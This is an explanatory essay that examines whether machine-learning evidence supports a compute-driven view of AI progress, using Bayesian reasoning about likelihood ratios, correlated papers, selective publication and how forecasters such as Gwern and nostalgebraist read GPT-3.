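# Does the machine-learning evidence support a compute-driven view of AI progress?

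## What does the compute-driven view of AI progress claim?

The compute-driven view of artificial intelligence holds that AI systems improve mainly because developers devote more computation to them, and that they will keep improving as long as the amount of computation grows. Developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bet that computing power will stay important. The view combines five separate claims, and people often take evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

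### The basic concepts

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The training data are the text, images or other examples from which the network learns. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the parameters so that the next prediction is slightly better. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 300 times as much.

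Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. A language model in this stage is trained to predict what comes next in passages from an enormous body of text. Loss measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen. The loss on each character is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the character that came next, and the overall loss is the average over many characters. A model that gives equal probability to all 256 possible values of a byte has a loss of 8 bits. If it always gave the right character a probability of one half, its loss would be 1 bit.

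*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, describes in round numbers how the loss falls as a language model trains. Learning how often each letter appears brings it to about 5 bits per character. Learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Later gains look tiny, even when they reflect important abilities. For example, a sentence might say that a woman named Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the difference. People predicting text in the same way reach about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the small remaining gap contains most of what we would call understanding,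 such as keeping track of who is dead, knowing what a freezer does to ice cream, and following an argument to its end.

Developers then refine the pre-trained model, partly through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's check, such as the right answer to a maths problem. Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model. A model uses much more of it when it writes out long intermediate reasoning before answering. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how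 long the task takes a skilled human.

### Sutton's lesson and Gwern's hypothesis

The best-known statement of the view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". Sutton argues that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers tend to work as though their computing power will stay fixed. On a fixed machine, the obvious way to improve results is to build in human knowledge of the problem. That works for a while, but then the gains level off. Meanwhile, computers become far faster, and simpler methods that can use the extra computation overtake the ones built on human knowledge. Sutton names two kinds of method that can use it, search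 (trying out many possible lines of action) and learning.

He gives four cases. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that used much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

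This is advice about research strategy. It includes no rate of improvement, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much progress a tenfold increase in compute should bring. Sutton also picked his cases with hindsight and lists no field where the general method had plenty of compute and still failed, so the reader can't judge how often the lesson is wrong. The vision case is a less clear example than it seems, because the networks that won still use convolution (the same small filter swept across every part of an image), which is a human idea about how images work.

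Gwern's essay makes a bolder claim, which it calls the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture (the layout of a network) that works at any size and that they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train larger and larger versions of it on enough varied data. More sophisticated behaviour then emerges by itself, because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. Gwern based this on GPT-3 and a string of similar results. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed it to have.

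Gwern suggests that this happens because networks learn the easiest solution that works, though researchers still disagree about why. For example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would take, and memorising is quicker to learn, so a small network trained briefly will memorise. But text from the Internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so a large network that trains on all of it for long enough eventually predicts better by encoding addition itself. The same pressure, applied to thousands of kinds of problem, would push the network towards general ways of learning.

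Gwern contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which the essay attributes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In this view, scale still matters, and each component of an intelligent system will be huge and expensive. But researchers must first find the right components, more or less reproducing a mammalian brain module by module, and compute mainly helps them do so. Gwern expected this approach to take another decade or two. Gwern inferred DeepMind's view from the company's habits, as an outsider, and DeepMind might have described it differently.

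Under both hypotheses, we should expect the best models to use more compute each year, so we can't tell the hypotheses apart from a chart of compute and ability rising together. We need to know whether new abilities appear when the same design grows, or only after someone adds a part. GPT-3 was evidence for the strong version, at least for text.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among the prominent defenders of the strong version. In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning to match the well-known ones for pre-training. Amodei replied that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".

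### Five claims under one name

| Claim | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises. | A larger training run ends with a loss well above the trend. |
| Capability | Models trained with more compute become better at tasks people care about. | Loss keeps falling while performance on useful tasks stands still. |
| Attribution | Growth in compute explains most of the past improvement of the best models. | New designs beat old ones by most of the observed gain when both get equal compute. |
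| Continuation | Compute will keep growing and will keep producing gains of similar size. | Spending stalls, or the next tenfold increase brings much less than the last. |
| Sufficiency | Scaling current methods is enough to reach general human-level ability. | Some ordinary human ability stays out of reach however large the models become. |

Thoughtful people disagree about which parts of the view to accept. Before GPT-3, Gwern accepted the loss claim but doubted the capability claim. Gwern granted that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but still found the argument unconvincing because training might need more text than exists, or a model might keep lowering its loss by learning facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason.

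Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, accepts that more compute makes better systems, but in conversation with Patel in November 2025 he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. So he would accept the attribution claim only for the later years. Bengio and colleagues go further on attribution, tracing the past decade's advances largely to larger training runs. But they do not endorse the continuation claim. They judge that progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and experts disagree about which.

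Sutskever doubts more strongly that scaling is enough. He told Patel that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, mostly because current models generalise so much worse than people do. After readers took this to mean that progress was about to stop, he clarified that scaling will keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

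Sutton himself also rejects the claim that compute is sufficient. In an interview that Patel published in September 2025 as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that large language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. In his account of the field's history, methods of that kind eventually lose to methods that learn from their own experience, and he expects the same to happen to language models. Patel replied that most future compute may well go into learning from experience, with a language model as the starting point. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle rules this out, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating about why.

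Some of the five claims could be true even if a claim above them were false. If investors stopped funding further scaling next year, for example, the continuation claim would be false, but the sufficiency claim could still be true because it is about what scaling would achieve if someone paid for it.

### Why "compute-driven" need not mean "compute alone"

Most of the compute a developer buys goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on scaling experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material that models generate), among other things. These estimates cover one company in one year, and Epoch AI based them on reports of OpenAI's total compute expenses and its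 own calculations of what each released model cost to train. The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario *AI 2027* predicts that the pattern will last, with the leading company giving 35% of its compute to research experiments and 20% to synthetic data.

Compute can drive progress by letting researchers run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Sutskever says that in the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, outperforms the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks but probably took less compute to train, which looks like evidence against the compute-driven view if one counts only training compute. However, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's annual spending on research compute was on course to rise from about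 $5 billion to about $9 billion.

But if every clever idea is credited to compute, no evidence could count against the view. To keep it testable, one has to ask whether finding the important ideas required large amounts of compute.

### Rival explanations

People who credit algorithmic insight answer that the major breakthroughs did not need much compute, and Sutskever gives strong examples. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors (GPUs). No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models today, used more than 64. On this view, progress jumps when someone has an idea, and the spending follows. Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer only gradually, as it performed well at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So finding the idea took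 little compute, but it took much more to pick it out from dozens of others that looked as good in small tests. Dividing the credit between insight and compute is partly a measurement problem, and estimates of software progress are attempts to solve it.

Better data is the next candidate explanation for AI progress. In pre-training, data and compute have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year and the compute used for the largest models about fivefold. Distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", provides evidence that data matters. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, so good data can replace a lot of computation. But someone had to build the teacher first, and Bengio and colleagues note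 that distillation cannot directly advance the best models. The two explanations differ most in what they predict will happen when the text runs out. If human writing was the real source of the gains, more compute will do little once models have absorbed all of it, unless RL or synthetic data can supply a replacement.

Another rival view is that AI progress will follow an S-shaped curve and level off, which is possible even if compute has caused all progress so far. Bengio and colleagues include a scenario from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, in which progress stalls before 2030. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. AI progress could level off because each increase in compute brings less improvement, or because compute stops increasing. The second possibility is worth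 taking seriously because, according to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the faster build-out that continued scaling needs would require dramatic economic changes.

Early on, forecasters can't easily tell an S-curve from an exponential. The standard S-curve is *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the growth rate and *t*₀ the midpoint. While *k*(*t*₀ − *t*) is above 3, the curve stays within 5% of a pure exponential, a gap smaller than the error in most measures of AI ability. By the midpoint, the exponential is twice as high. Gwern had suspected that the scaling curves would bend by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that mark without a visible bend. This is evidence against an early ceiling, but much weaker evidence against a later one. Aircraft speeds, for example, were still climbing in 1955 but later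 levelled off.

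## How should a stream of research results change a forecaster's confidence?

GPT-3's scaling curve didn't bend, but how much that counts against a ceiling depends on how probable the result was under each theory. A forecaster who believed in a ceiling near 100 billion parameters might have given it a probability of 0.1, and one who believed in no ceiling might have given it 0.9. But a forecaster who believed in a much higher ceiling would also have given it 0.9. So the result favours no ceiling over a ceiling near 100 billion parameters by 9 to 1, but doesn't favour no ceiling over a much higher one.

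Each of these comparisons is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A forecaster who gives the claim a 10% probability therefore has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise those odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

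With many pieces of evidence, it is easier to take logarithms, so that forecasters add instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing scored evidence this way while breaking codes in 1940 and 1941, with I. J. Good as his statistical assistant. Turing measured evidence in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good calls the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence, and a forecaster adds it to the old log-odds to get the new ones. A ratio of 2 always adds about 3 decibans, whether it moves the forecaster from 50% to 67% or from 98% to 99%. Good's *Weight of Evidence* suggests that one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, is roughly the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive.

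### Twenty papers may carry the information of five

Suppose a forecaster gives the capability claim a 10% probability, then reads twenty papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in its favour. Each paper adds 0.8 decibans of evidence, which is less than Good thinks most people would notice. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and the forecaster should end at about 81%. If they carry only as much information as five such papers would independently, the multiplier is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the forecaster should end at about 22%.

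Luck also matters, even with independent papers. Good reports a result of Turing's that applies when the weight of evidence follows a normal distribution. If the expected weight in favour of a true claim is 16 decibans, which is about what the twenty papers provide, there is still a one-in-six chance that the actual weight will be less than 4, which would also leave the forecaster at about 22%.

Results are independent in the sense needed here if learning one doesn't change the probability of the others, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Otherwise, the forecaster has to judge how surprising the second paper would be to someone who had already read the first. If the first paper makes the second predictable whether or not the claim is true, the second has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the forecaster's confidence.

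Papers on scaling rarely meet this condition. Most recent ones study transformers, train them on overlapping collections of web text and test them on the same benchmarks. If a benchmark's answers have leaked onto the web, every model trained on that text may get an inflated score, and twenty papers could repeat the same mistake. The largest experiments also come from the few organisations that can afford them. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), cites five works on how the loss of language models changes with scale, all from OpenAI or DeepMind. It also cites Hestness and colleagues, who found similar patterns in vision, language and audio in 2017. A result from audio shares less with the others, so it should change a forecaster's confidence more than another paper on transformers and web text.

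Even a small overlap greatly reduces how much information a set of papers carries. If every pair among *n* similar measurements has a correlation of ρ, together they carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones (this is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution). At a correlation of only 0.16, twenty papers carry as much information as about five independent ones. Even an unlimited number of papers would not carry much more than six, which would leave the forecaster in the example at 26%.

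Results from laboratories that share nothing can also overlap as evidence, because "the claim is false" usually covers several possibilities. For example, a larger training run might succeed with probability 0.8 if the continuation claim is true. If the claim is false, the gains might stop early, so that a run at today's scale succeeds with probability 0.2, or late, so that it succeeds with probability 0.8, just as if the claim were true. If an early and a late stop are equally likely, the average is 0.5, and the first success has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Ten independent successes with that ratio would multiply the odds by 110, but these successes only help rule out an early stop, so no number of them can more than double the odds. To rule out a late stop, a forecaster needs results from much larger runs. Good, who credits the statistician Herman Rubin, makes the general point that one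 can usually just add up weights of evidence only when every result has one definite probability if the claim is true and one if it is false.

### Selective publication weakens published successes

Forecasters also see only the results somebody chose to release. Suppose an experiment succeeds with probability 0.8 if a claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. For a forecaster who sees every result, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. Now suppose researchers publish 90% of their successes but only 30% of their failures. If the claim is true, 72% of all experiments become published successes and 6% become published failures, so successes make up 92% of the literature. If the claim is false, the figures are 45% and 15%, so successes make up 75% of the literature.

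The likelihood ratio of a published success is therefore 0.92 / 0.75, or about 1.23. Ten published successes multiply the odds by about 8, which should raise a forecaster's confidence from 10% to 47%. A forecaster who forgets about the unpublished failures will multiply the odds by 110 instead and end at 92%.

The same filter makes a published failure more informative. A failure counts against the claim by 3.25 to 1 at these publication rates, up from 2.5 to 1 without selection, and that is enough to cancel five published successes.

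Forecasters can avoid much of the problem when developers announce experiments in advance. If forecasters know that a run took place, a published success regains its full likelihood ratio of 1.6 (0.72 / 0.45). A missing report also becomes evidence against the claim, by nearly 2 to 1, because a run goes unreported 22% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false.

These publication rates are only illustrative, and AI companies could even publish a smaller share of their successes than of their failures. A company has good reason to advertise an impressive model, but it may also want to keep a successful method secret from its competitors. If researchers published 30% of successes and 90% of failures, a published success would have a ratio of about 2.3, which is higher than if they published everything. Patel points out that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement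 learning to match those for pre-training, but a forecaster can't tell from that alone whether the laboratories found no such law or found one and kept it secret.

### Evidence that a forecaster already expects

Suppose a forecaster is fairly sure that next year's papers will favour scaling. Should they raise their credence now? Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, answers with a short piece of algebra. With *H* for the claim, *E* for the favourable result and a vertical bar for "given":

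P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not-*E*) × P(not-*E*)

A forecaster's present confidence must equal the average of the confidence levels they might hold in the future, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average is higher, they are inconsistent and should raise their confidence now.

The direction of the next change in a forecaster's confidence can be predictable even though the expected change is zero. A forecaster who is 90% confident in a claim and faces one more experiment with the probabilities above (0.8 and 0.5, with no selection) should expect a success 77% of the time, which would raise their confidence by 3.5 points to 93.5%. The other 23% of the time, a failure would lower it by nearly 12 points to about 78%. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and loss cancel exactly. So someone who is already confident in scaling should gain little confidence from each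 new success and lose much more from a failure.

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) studies how people break this rule. It concerns the risk of catastrophe from AI, but the arithmetic applies to any claim. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". This person would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if the model is scary smart and at 10% if it isn't, so to be consistent they should already be at 42%. But the scary model seems abstract from a distance, so they guess that seeing it would move them only to 20%, and today they say 18%. When the model arrives as expected, they jump to 50%, although little has happened that they didn't predict. Someone can make the same mistake about scaling if they agree that the next model will probably be on trend and are then amazed when it is.

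Carlsmith admits that the argument applies only to people who trust their future judgment. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to get carried away by the excitement of a product launch has no reason to change their forecast in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his later judgment more, because he will have seen more data by then.

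Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a forecaster can consider a large rise in their own credence. They should give at most a 1/*x* chance to an *x*-fold rise, since otherwise that possibility alone would push their expected future credence above their current one. For the forecaster at 10% in the first example, reaching 81% is roughly an eightfold rise, so they should give it at most about a 12% chance. If they think the next twenty papers are likely to raise their credence to 81%, their 10% is too low.

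A forecaster can reasonably expect their confidence in a claim to rise slightly, even if they think the claim is probably false. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and knows that if there isn't, they will see a sign saying so after the first mile. One in ten such waterfalls is deadly, so their risk of death is 8% now and will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. A sceptic about the sufficiency claim could be in a similar position. If they expect models to stay on trend for several years before any barrier shows, they should expect to become a little less sceptical during that time. The example doesn't justify expecting a large rise, such as from 8% to 50%.

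The same limits apply to people who change their minds with every headline. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers a forecaster who expects to swing from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the whole sequence has a probability of at most half a percent. A forecaster who often moves between "scaling is over" and "scaling is back" is probably reacting too strongly to each piece of news.

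### A claim needs to have something that would count against it

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the priest Friedrich Spee, who described the logic of witch trials in 1631. A bad life proved the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, since witches supposedly tried to look virtuous. A believer in scaling can make the same mistake by treating a big gain as proof that scale works and a small one as proof that the model wasn't big enough. Someone who hears about only one of the two cases won't notice the trick, which is why Yudkowsky says scientists write down their predictions before the experiment.

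Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the compute-driven view's claim about loss is falsifiable, because loss could flatten instead of continuing to fall along the predicted curve. They don't think the bolder claim, that new cognitive abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls, is falsifiable, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. Their criticism is fair for that version of the claim, but a forecaster can make a testable claim without listing exact abilities. For example, they could give a 70% chance that a model with ten times the compute will score at least 15 points higher on a particular benchmark.

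Critics of scaling can be vague too. In *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Lang complains that people who say "scaling breaks down" could mean any of six very different things. The table pairs these meanings with the claims they would most directly weaken.

| What "scaling breaks down" could mean | Claim it would damage |
|---|---|
| Loss no longer follows a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, even after subtracting the part that no model could remove. | Loss |
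| Loss stays on the line, but performance on useful tasks doesn't improve. | Capability |
| Performance improves, but too slowly to justify the cost of more scaling of this kind. | Continuation |
| One of these happens, and synthetic or better data doesn't help. | The same claim, with one way of rescuing it gone |
| No kind of model benefits reasonably from a scale-up, including reasoning models and agents. | Capability, continuation and sufficiency |
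| Nothing developers can scale in the next two or three years succeeds well enough to justify clusters costing about $100 billion. | Continuation |

None of the six results would show how much past progress came from compute, so someone could accept any of them and still hold the attribution claim.

One reply to Lang asks people who say "scaling works" to be just as specific, and then tries to rank the scenarios. The commenter takes the scaling thesis to mean roughly that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important jobs. They say the last three scenarios would falsify it. Of the others, they rank the third as the strongest evidence against it, followed by the second and then the first. But the second scenario, in which useful performance stops improving, directly contradicts the thesis as stated, while the third is compatible with it because performance still improves,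 though slowly. The commenter seems to be judging the thesis by whether scaling is worth the money rather than by the definition they gave.

Another commenter thought the evidence at the time pointed to a mixture of the third and fourth scenarios, but said the implications would be much larger if the first were the cause. Some people inside the laboratories must have known whether the curves were bending, so outsiders also faced a problem of selective publication.

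Elsewhere on the same page, Lang suggests that the laboratories may be scaling the wrong thing. More scaling might bring more progress if models learned from interacting with the world as well as from a fixed collection of text. One commenter objects that this changes the question, because people who discuss barriers to scaling want to know whether doing more of the same will keep producing gains as it has in recent years. Someone might always find a new method that works, the commenter says, but until then it remains a hypothesis. Another commenter answers that a plateau in the old method wouldn't mean a plateau for systems built on language models, and that many people wrongly infer the second from the first. Both are right, so a forecaster should estimate the probability that the current method keeps working separately from the probability that some method, current or new, does.

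Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, showed how much the definition of scaling matters in a comment that Willison (2024) reposted. He accepted that scaling was hitting a wall in a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less than their predecessors on hard benchmarks. But he thought this was false in a larger sense, because developers could now also scale the compute a model uses after training. A forecaster can count the success of that kind of compute as a confirmed prediction only if their claim already included it. Adding it afterwards makes a new claim, which needs its own evidence.

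Revising a claim to accommodate a failure weakens the support it gets from past successes. With the probabilities used earlier, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. A defender can raise this to 0.8 by saying that the probability of failure under the claim was always 40%. But then the probability of success was only 60%, so the defender has to lower the ratio for every success, including past ones, from 1.6 to 1.2.

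Forecasters can avoid this by deciding in advance what would change their minds. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a post inspired by Carlsmith's essay, gives predictions for the following year or so and explains how the writer should update if they are wrong. The writer calls the forecasts speculative and imprecise, but even a rough prediction makes it harder to reinterpret a failure later.

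### Aren't the likelihoods invented?

A sceptic can object that this arithmetic rests on made-up numbers. Nobody has measured how often a benchmark score would jump if the sufficiency claim were false. A forecaster who wants to reach 80% can choose likelihoods that lead there, and the decimals will make a guess look more precise than it is.

Statisticians have raised this worry about much simpler cases. In the discussion printed with Good's paper, Rubin said that he could not conceivably state his prior or posterior probabilities even for an example about drawing balls from an urn. He added that a hypothesis must be false if it is too specific, although a broad enough one can be true, and that it may still be reasonable to act as if the overly specific hypothesis were true. Carlsmith mocks false precision with an imaginary conversation about the chance that the next president will be a potato.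 Someone pressed for a number says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰, and a pedant accuses them of an enormous change of mind, even though neither number described anything they believed.

Good considered probabilities with upper and lower limits more fundamental than exact ones, which he used mainly for simplicity. He also argued that the ratio of two probabilities is often easier to judge than the probabilities themselves. Nobody can say how probable a particular set of benchmark scores was, but a forecaster may be able to say whether the scores were about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, or twice as likely if it is true. Good suggested splitting the evidence into pieces, judging them separately and checking that the judgments agree. He also recommended imagining that the evidence arrived in a different order. A forecaster who would have been much less impressed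 by a result if they had read it first has probably let the order affect their judgment.

Ranges also show which guesses make a difference. This table gives the final credence of a forecaster who starts at 10%, for several likelihood ratios and several estimates of how many independent results the literature is equivalent to.

| Likelihood ratio of each result | Worth 5 results | Worth 10 results | Worth 20 results |
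|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15% | 22% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 22% | 41% | 81% |
| 1.4 | 37% | 76% | 99% |

The answers run from 15% to 99%, so the sceptic is right that twenty papers don't determine a credence by themselves. But someone who thinks the papers are worth about five independent results should stay below 40% at any of these ratios. Two people who disagree about the conclusion may therefore be disagreeing about how much the papers overlap, which they can investigate by comparing the data, models and benchmarks the papers used.

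The calculation also works backwards. If someone says the literature raised their confidence in a claim from 10% to 90%, it must have multiplied their odds by 81. With twenty independent results, each would need to be only about 1.25 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. With five, that ratio would have to be about 2.4, and a critic can reasonably ask which five results were such strong evidence.

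A range for the likelihood ratio doesn't help when the forecaster can't tell whether the ratio is above or below 1. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalls that in 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. This could be read as support for the compute-driven view, but some people calculated that at this pace a training run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, and concluded that AI progress would soon stall unless general human-level AI arrived first. The commenter says the doubling time was probably more like six to ten months, so compute had been growing more slowly than OpenAI thought and could keep growing for longer.

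## How have forecasters changed their minds about scaling?

Gwern Branwen defended the strong scaling hypothesis in 2020 after doubting it for much of the previous fifteen years. He looked back on how his view changed in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* in August 2024.

In the mid-2000s Gwern read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued that once computers were as powerful as the brain, researchers would find a neural network design to match it, and that until then AI research was more or less futile. Gwern thought this was magical thinking. Good algorithms seemed to need difficult mathematics and deep insight, and he didn't see how buying computers could supply either. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, extended Moravec's and Kurzweil's trends on his blog and predicted the first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025, and artificial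 general intelligence (AGI, AI with general human-level ability) by 2030. Gwern followed the blog but expected AGI well after 2050.

When AlexNet won in 2012, Gwern considered it an impressive success for Moravec's side but wondered whether it was isolated. Over the next few years, he noticed the datasets and models getting bigger in the papers he read. Researchers went from training on one GPU to two and then eight, and every day someone seemed to have applied the same kind of network to a new problem. Gwern compares these papers to drops of water falling on him every few days. He remembers the world looking more and more like the one Moravec had described, without any single moment of discovery.

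GPT-2 could summarise a text if the prompt hinted that it should, which made him seriously consider whether Moravec had been right. He calls GPT-3 "the crucial test". It was one of the largest scale-ups in the history of neural networks, so its results should have been far better than GPT-2's if scaling worked and unimpressive if it didn't. He decided that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg were right after seeing a chart near the start of the GPT-3 paper that showed how well the model learned from a few examples.

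Gwern says that from AlexNet onwards, his estimate for AGI came closer by about two years every year. By 2024 he was using 2028 as a starting point for his personal plans. Twelve years of revisions in the same direction can be consistent with the conservation of expected evidence if there was a small risk of a large move the other way. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance each year that their expected date will come two years closer, and a 10% chance that deep learning will stall and push it back by 18 years. On average they expect no change, yet there is a 28% chance that the date will come closer twelve years in a row. Gwern doesn't say whether he weighed the risk of a stall this way.

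Gwern's view of scaling did not change steadily. In the 2020 essay, he admitted that he had read the results of several large models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, as signs that the scaling curves had started to bend, even though the published scaling laws suggested otherwise. He was drifting towards this wrong conclusion a few months before the paper that convinced him. He also thinks he overshot after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, when large reinforcement learning projects failed to solve hard problems outside games.

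Gwern argues that many researchers took longer than he did to change their minds about scaling because most hadn't noticed the relevant results, such as the 2017 scaling paper by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu. He also argues that papers tend to present a new method as the product of insight when its inventors found it by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers who know that their own discovery was lucky may still believe that other laboratories make theirs through insight. If he is right, the published literature understates how much compute contributed to past progress. But he offers only a few examples, and someone who already believes in scaling will find such examples easily.

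Patel interviewed Gwern because Gwern had been right about scaling. Someone else may have followed a different trend for the same fifteen years, updated just as carefully and been wrong, but few people would interview them. Gwern's account is therefore better evidence of what it takes to convince a sceptic than of how to forecast well.

### Two readings of the GPT-3 paper

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who worked with language models and ran a chatbot built on GPT-2, criticized it in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed how much a transformer improved when made far bigger, which few people knew at the time. By 2020, other groups had trained models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and he said that extrapolating from the earlier models would have led him to predict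 better results than it achieved.

The commenter dxu replied that nostalgebraist hadn't written down any such prediction, and suspected hindsight. The complaint is fair, although a forecaster who had seen three successive scale-ups work had good reason to expect a fourth to work.

The two readers also started from different graphs. OpenAI's main claim was that GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt. On his first reading, nostalgebraist found only one graph of performance against the number of examples. It showed that on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the model did better with one example than with none but barely improved with more. He had missed an earlier graph, probably the one that convinced Gwern, which showed that larger models gained more from extra examples. When he found it, he agreed it was more impressive but didn't change his conclusion.

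He put more weight on an appendix that plotted each benchmark separately against model size. On many reading-comprehension and common-sense tests, the curve was nearly flat by 175 billion parameters and still well below the scores of smaller models trained specifically for the test. On others, the results were too noisy to interpret. He saw clearer gains in translation and a few reasoning tests. He argued that more of these curves should have been heading toward human level if learning from examples were on its way to reaching it.

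Dxu looked at the same plots and saw sudden improvements. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance was flat from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters and then jumped at 175 billion. Arithmetic hardly improved until 6.7 billion and then rose quickly. Dxu suggested that the flat curves might also jump if someone trained a still larger model. Nostalgebraist went back to the graphs and decided that most of the jumps were noise from having too few measurements. The plots had too few model sizes for either of them to settle the question. Another commenter later reported that someone had closed half the gap on one of the flat tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, just by writing better prompts, so at least one of the curves had understated what the model could do.

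One GPT-3 result excited nostalgebraist more than it did OpenAI's researchers. They gave the model definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them in sentences, and it apparently succeeded six times out of six. He couldn't understand why they hadn't tested this on a larger sample. A model that succeeds only 60% of the time would still get all six right about one time in twenty, so the result was promising but left a lot of room for doubt.

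Gwern agreed that the standard benchmarks hardly showed the leap. He wrote that the results on learning from examples might have shown it, but only to someone who already thought that kind of learning was important. This weakens his later description of GPT-3 as a crucial test, because such a test needs an agreed standard for success. Two well-informed people read the paper in the same week and disagreed about whether GPT-3 had passed.

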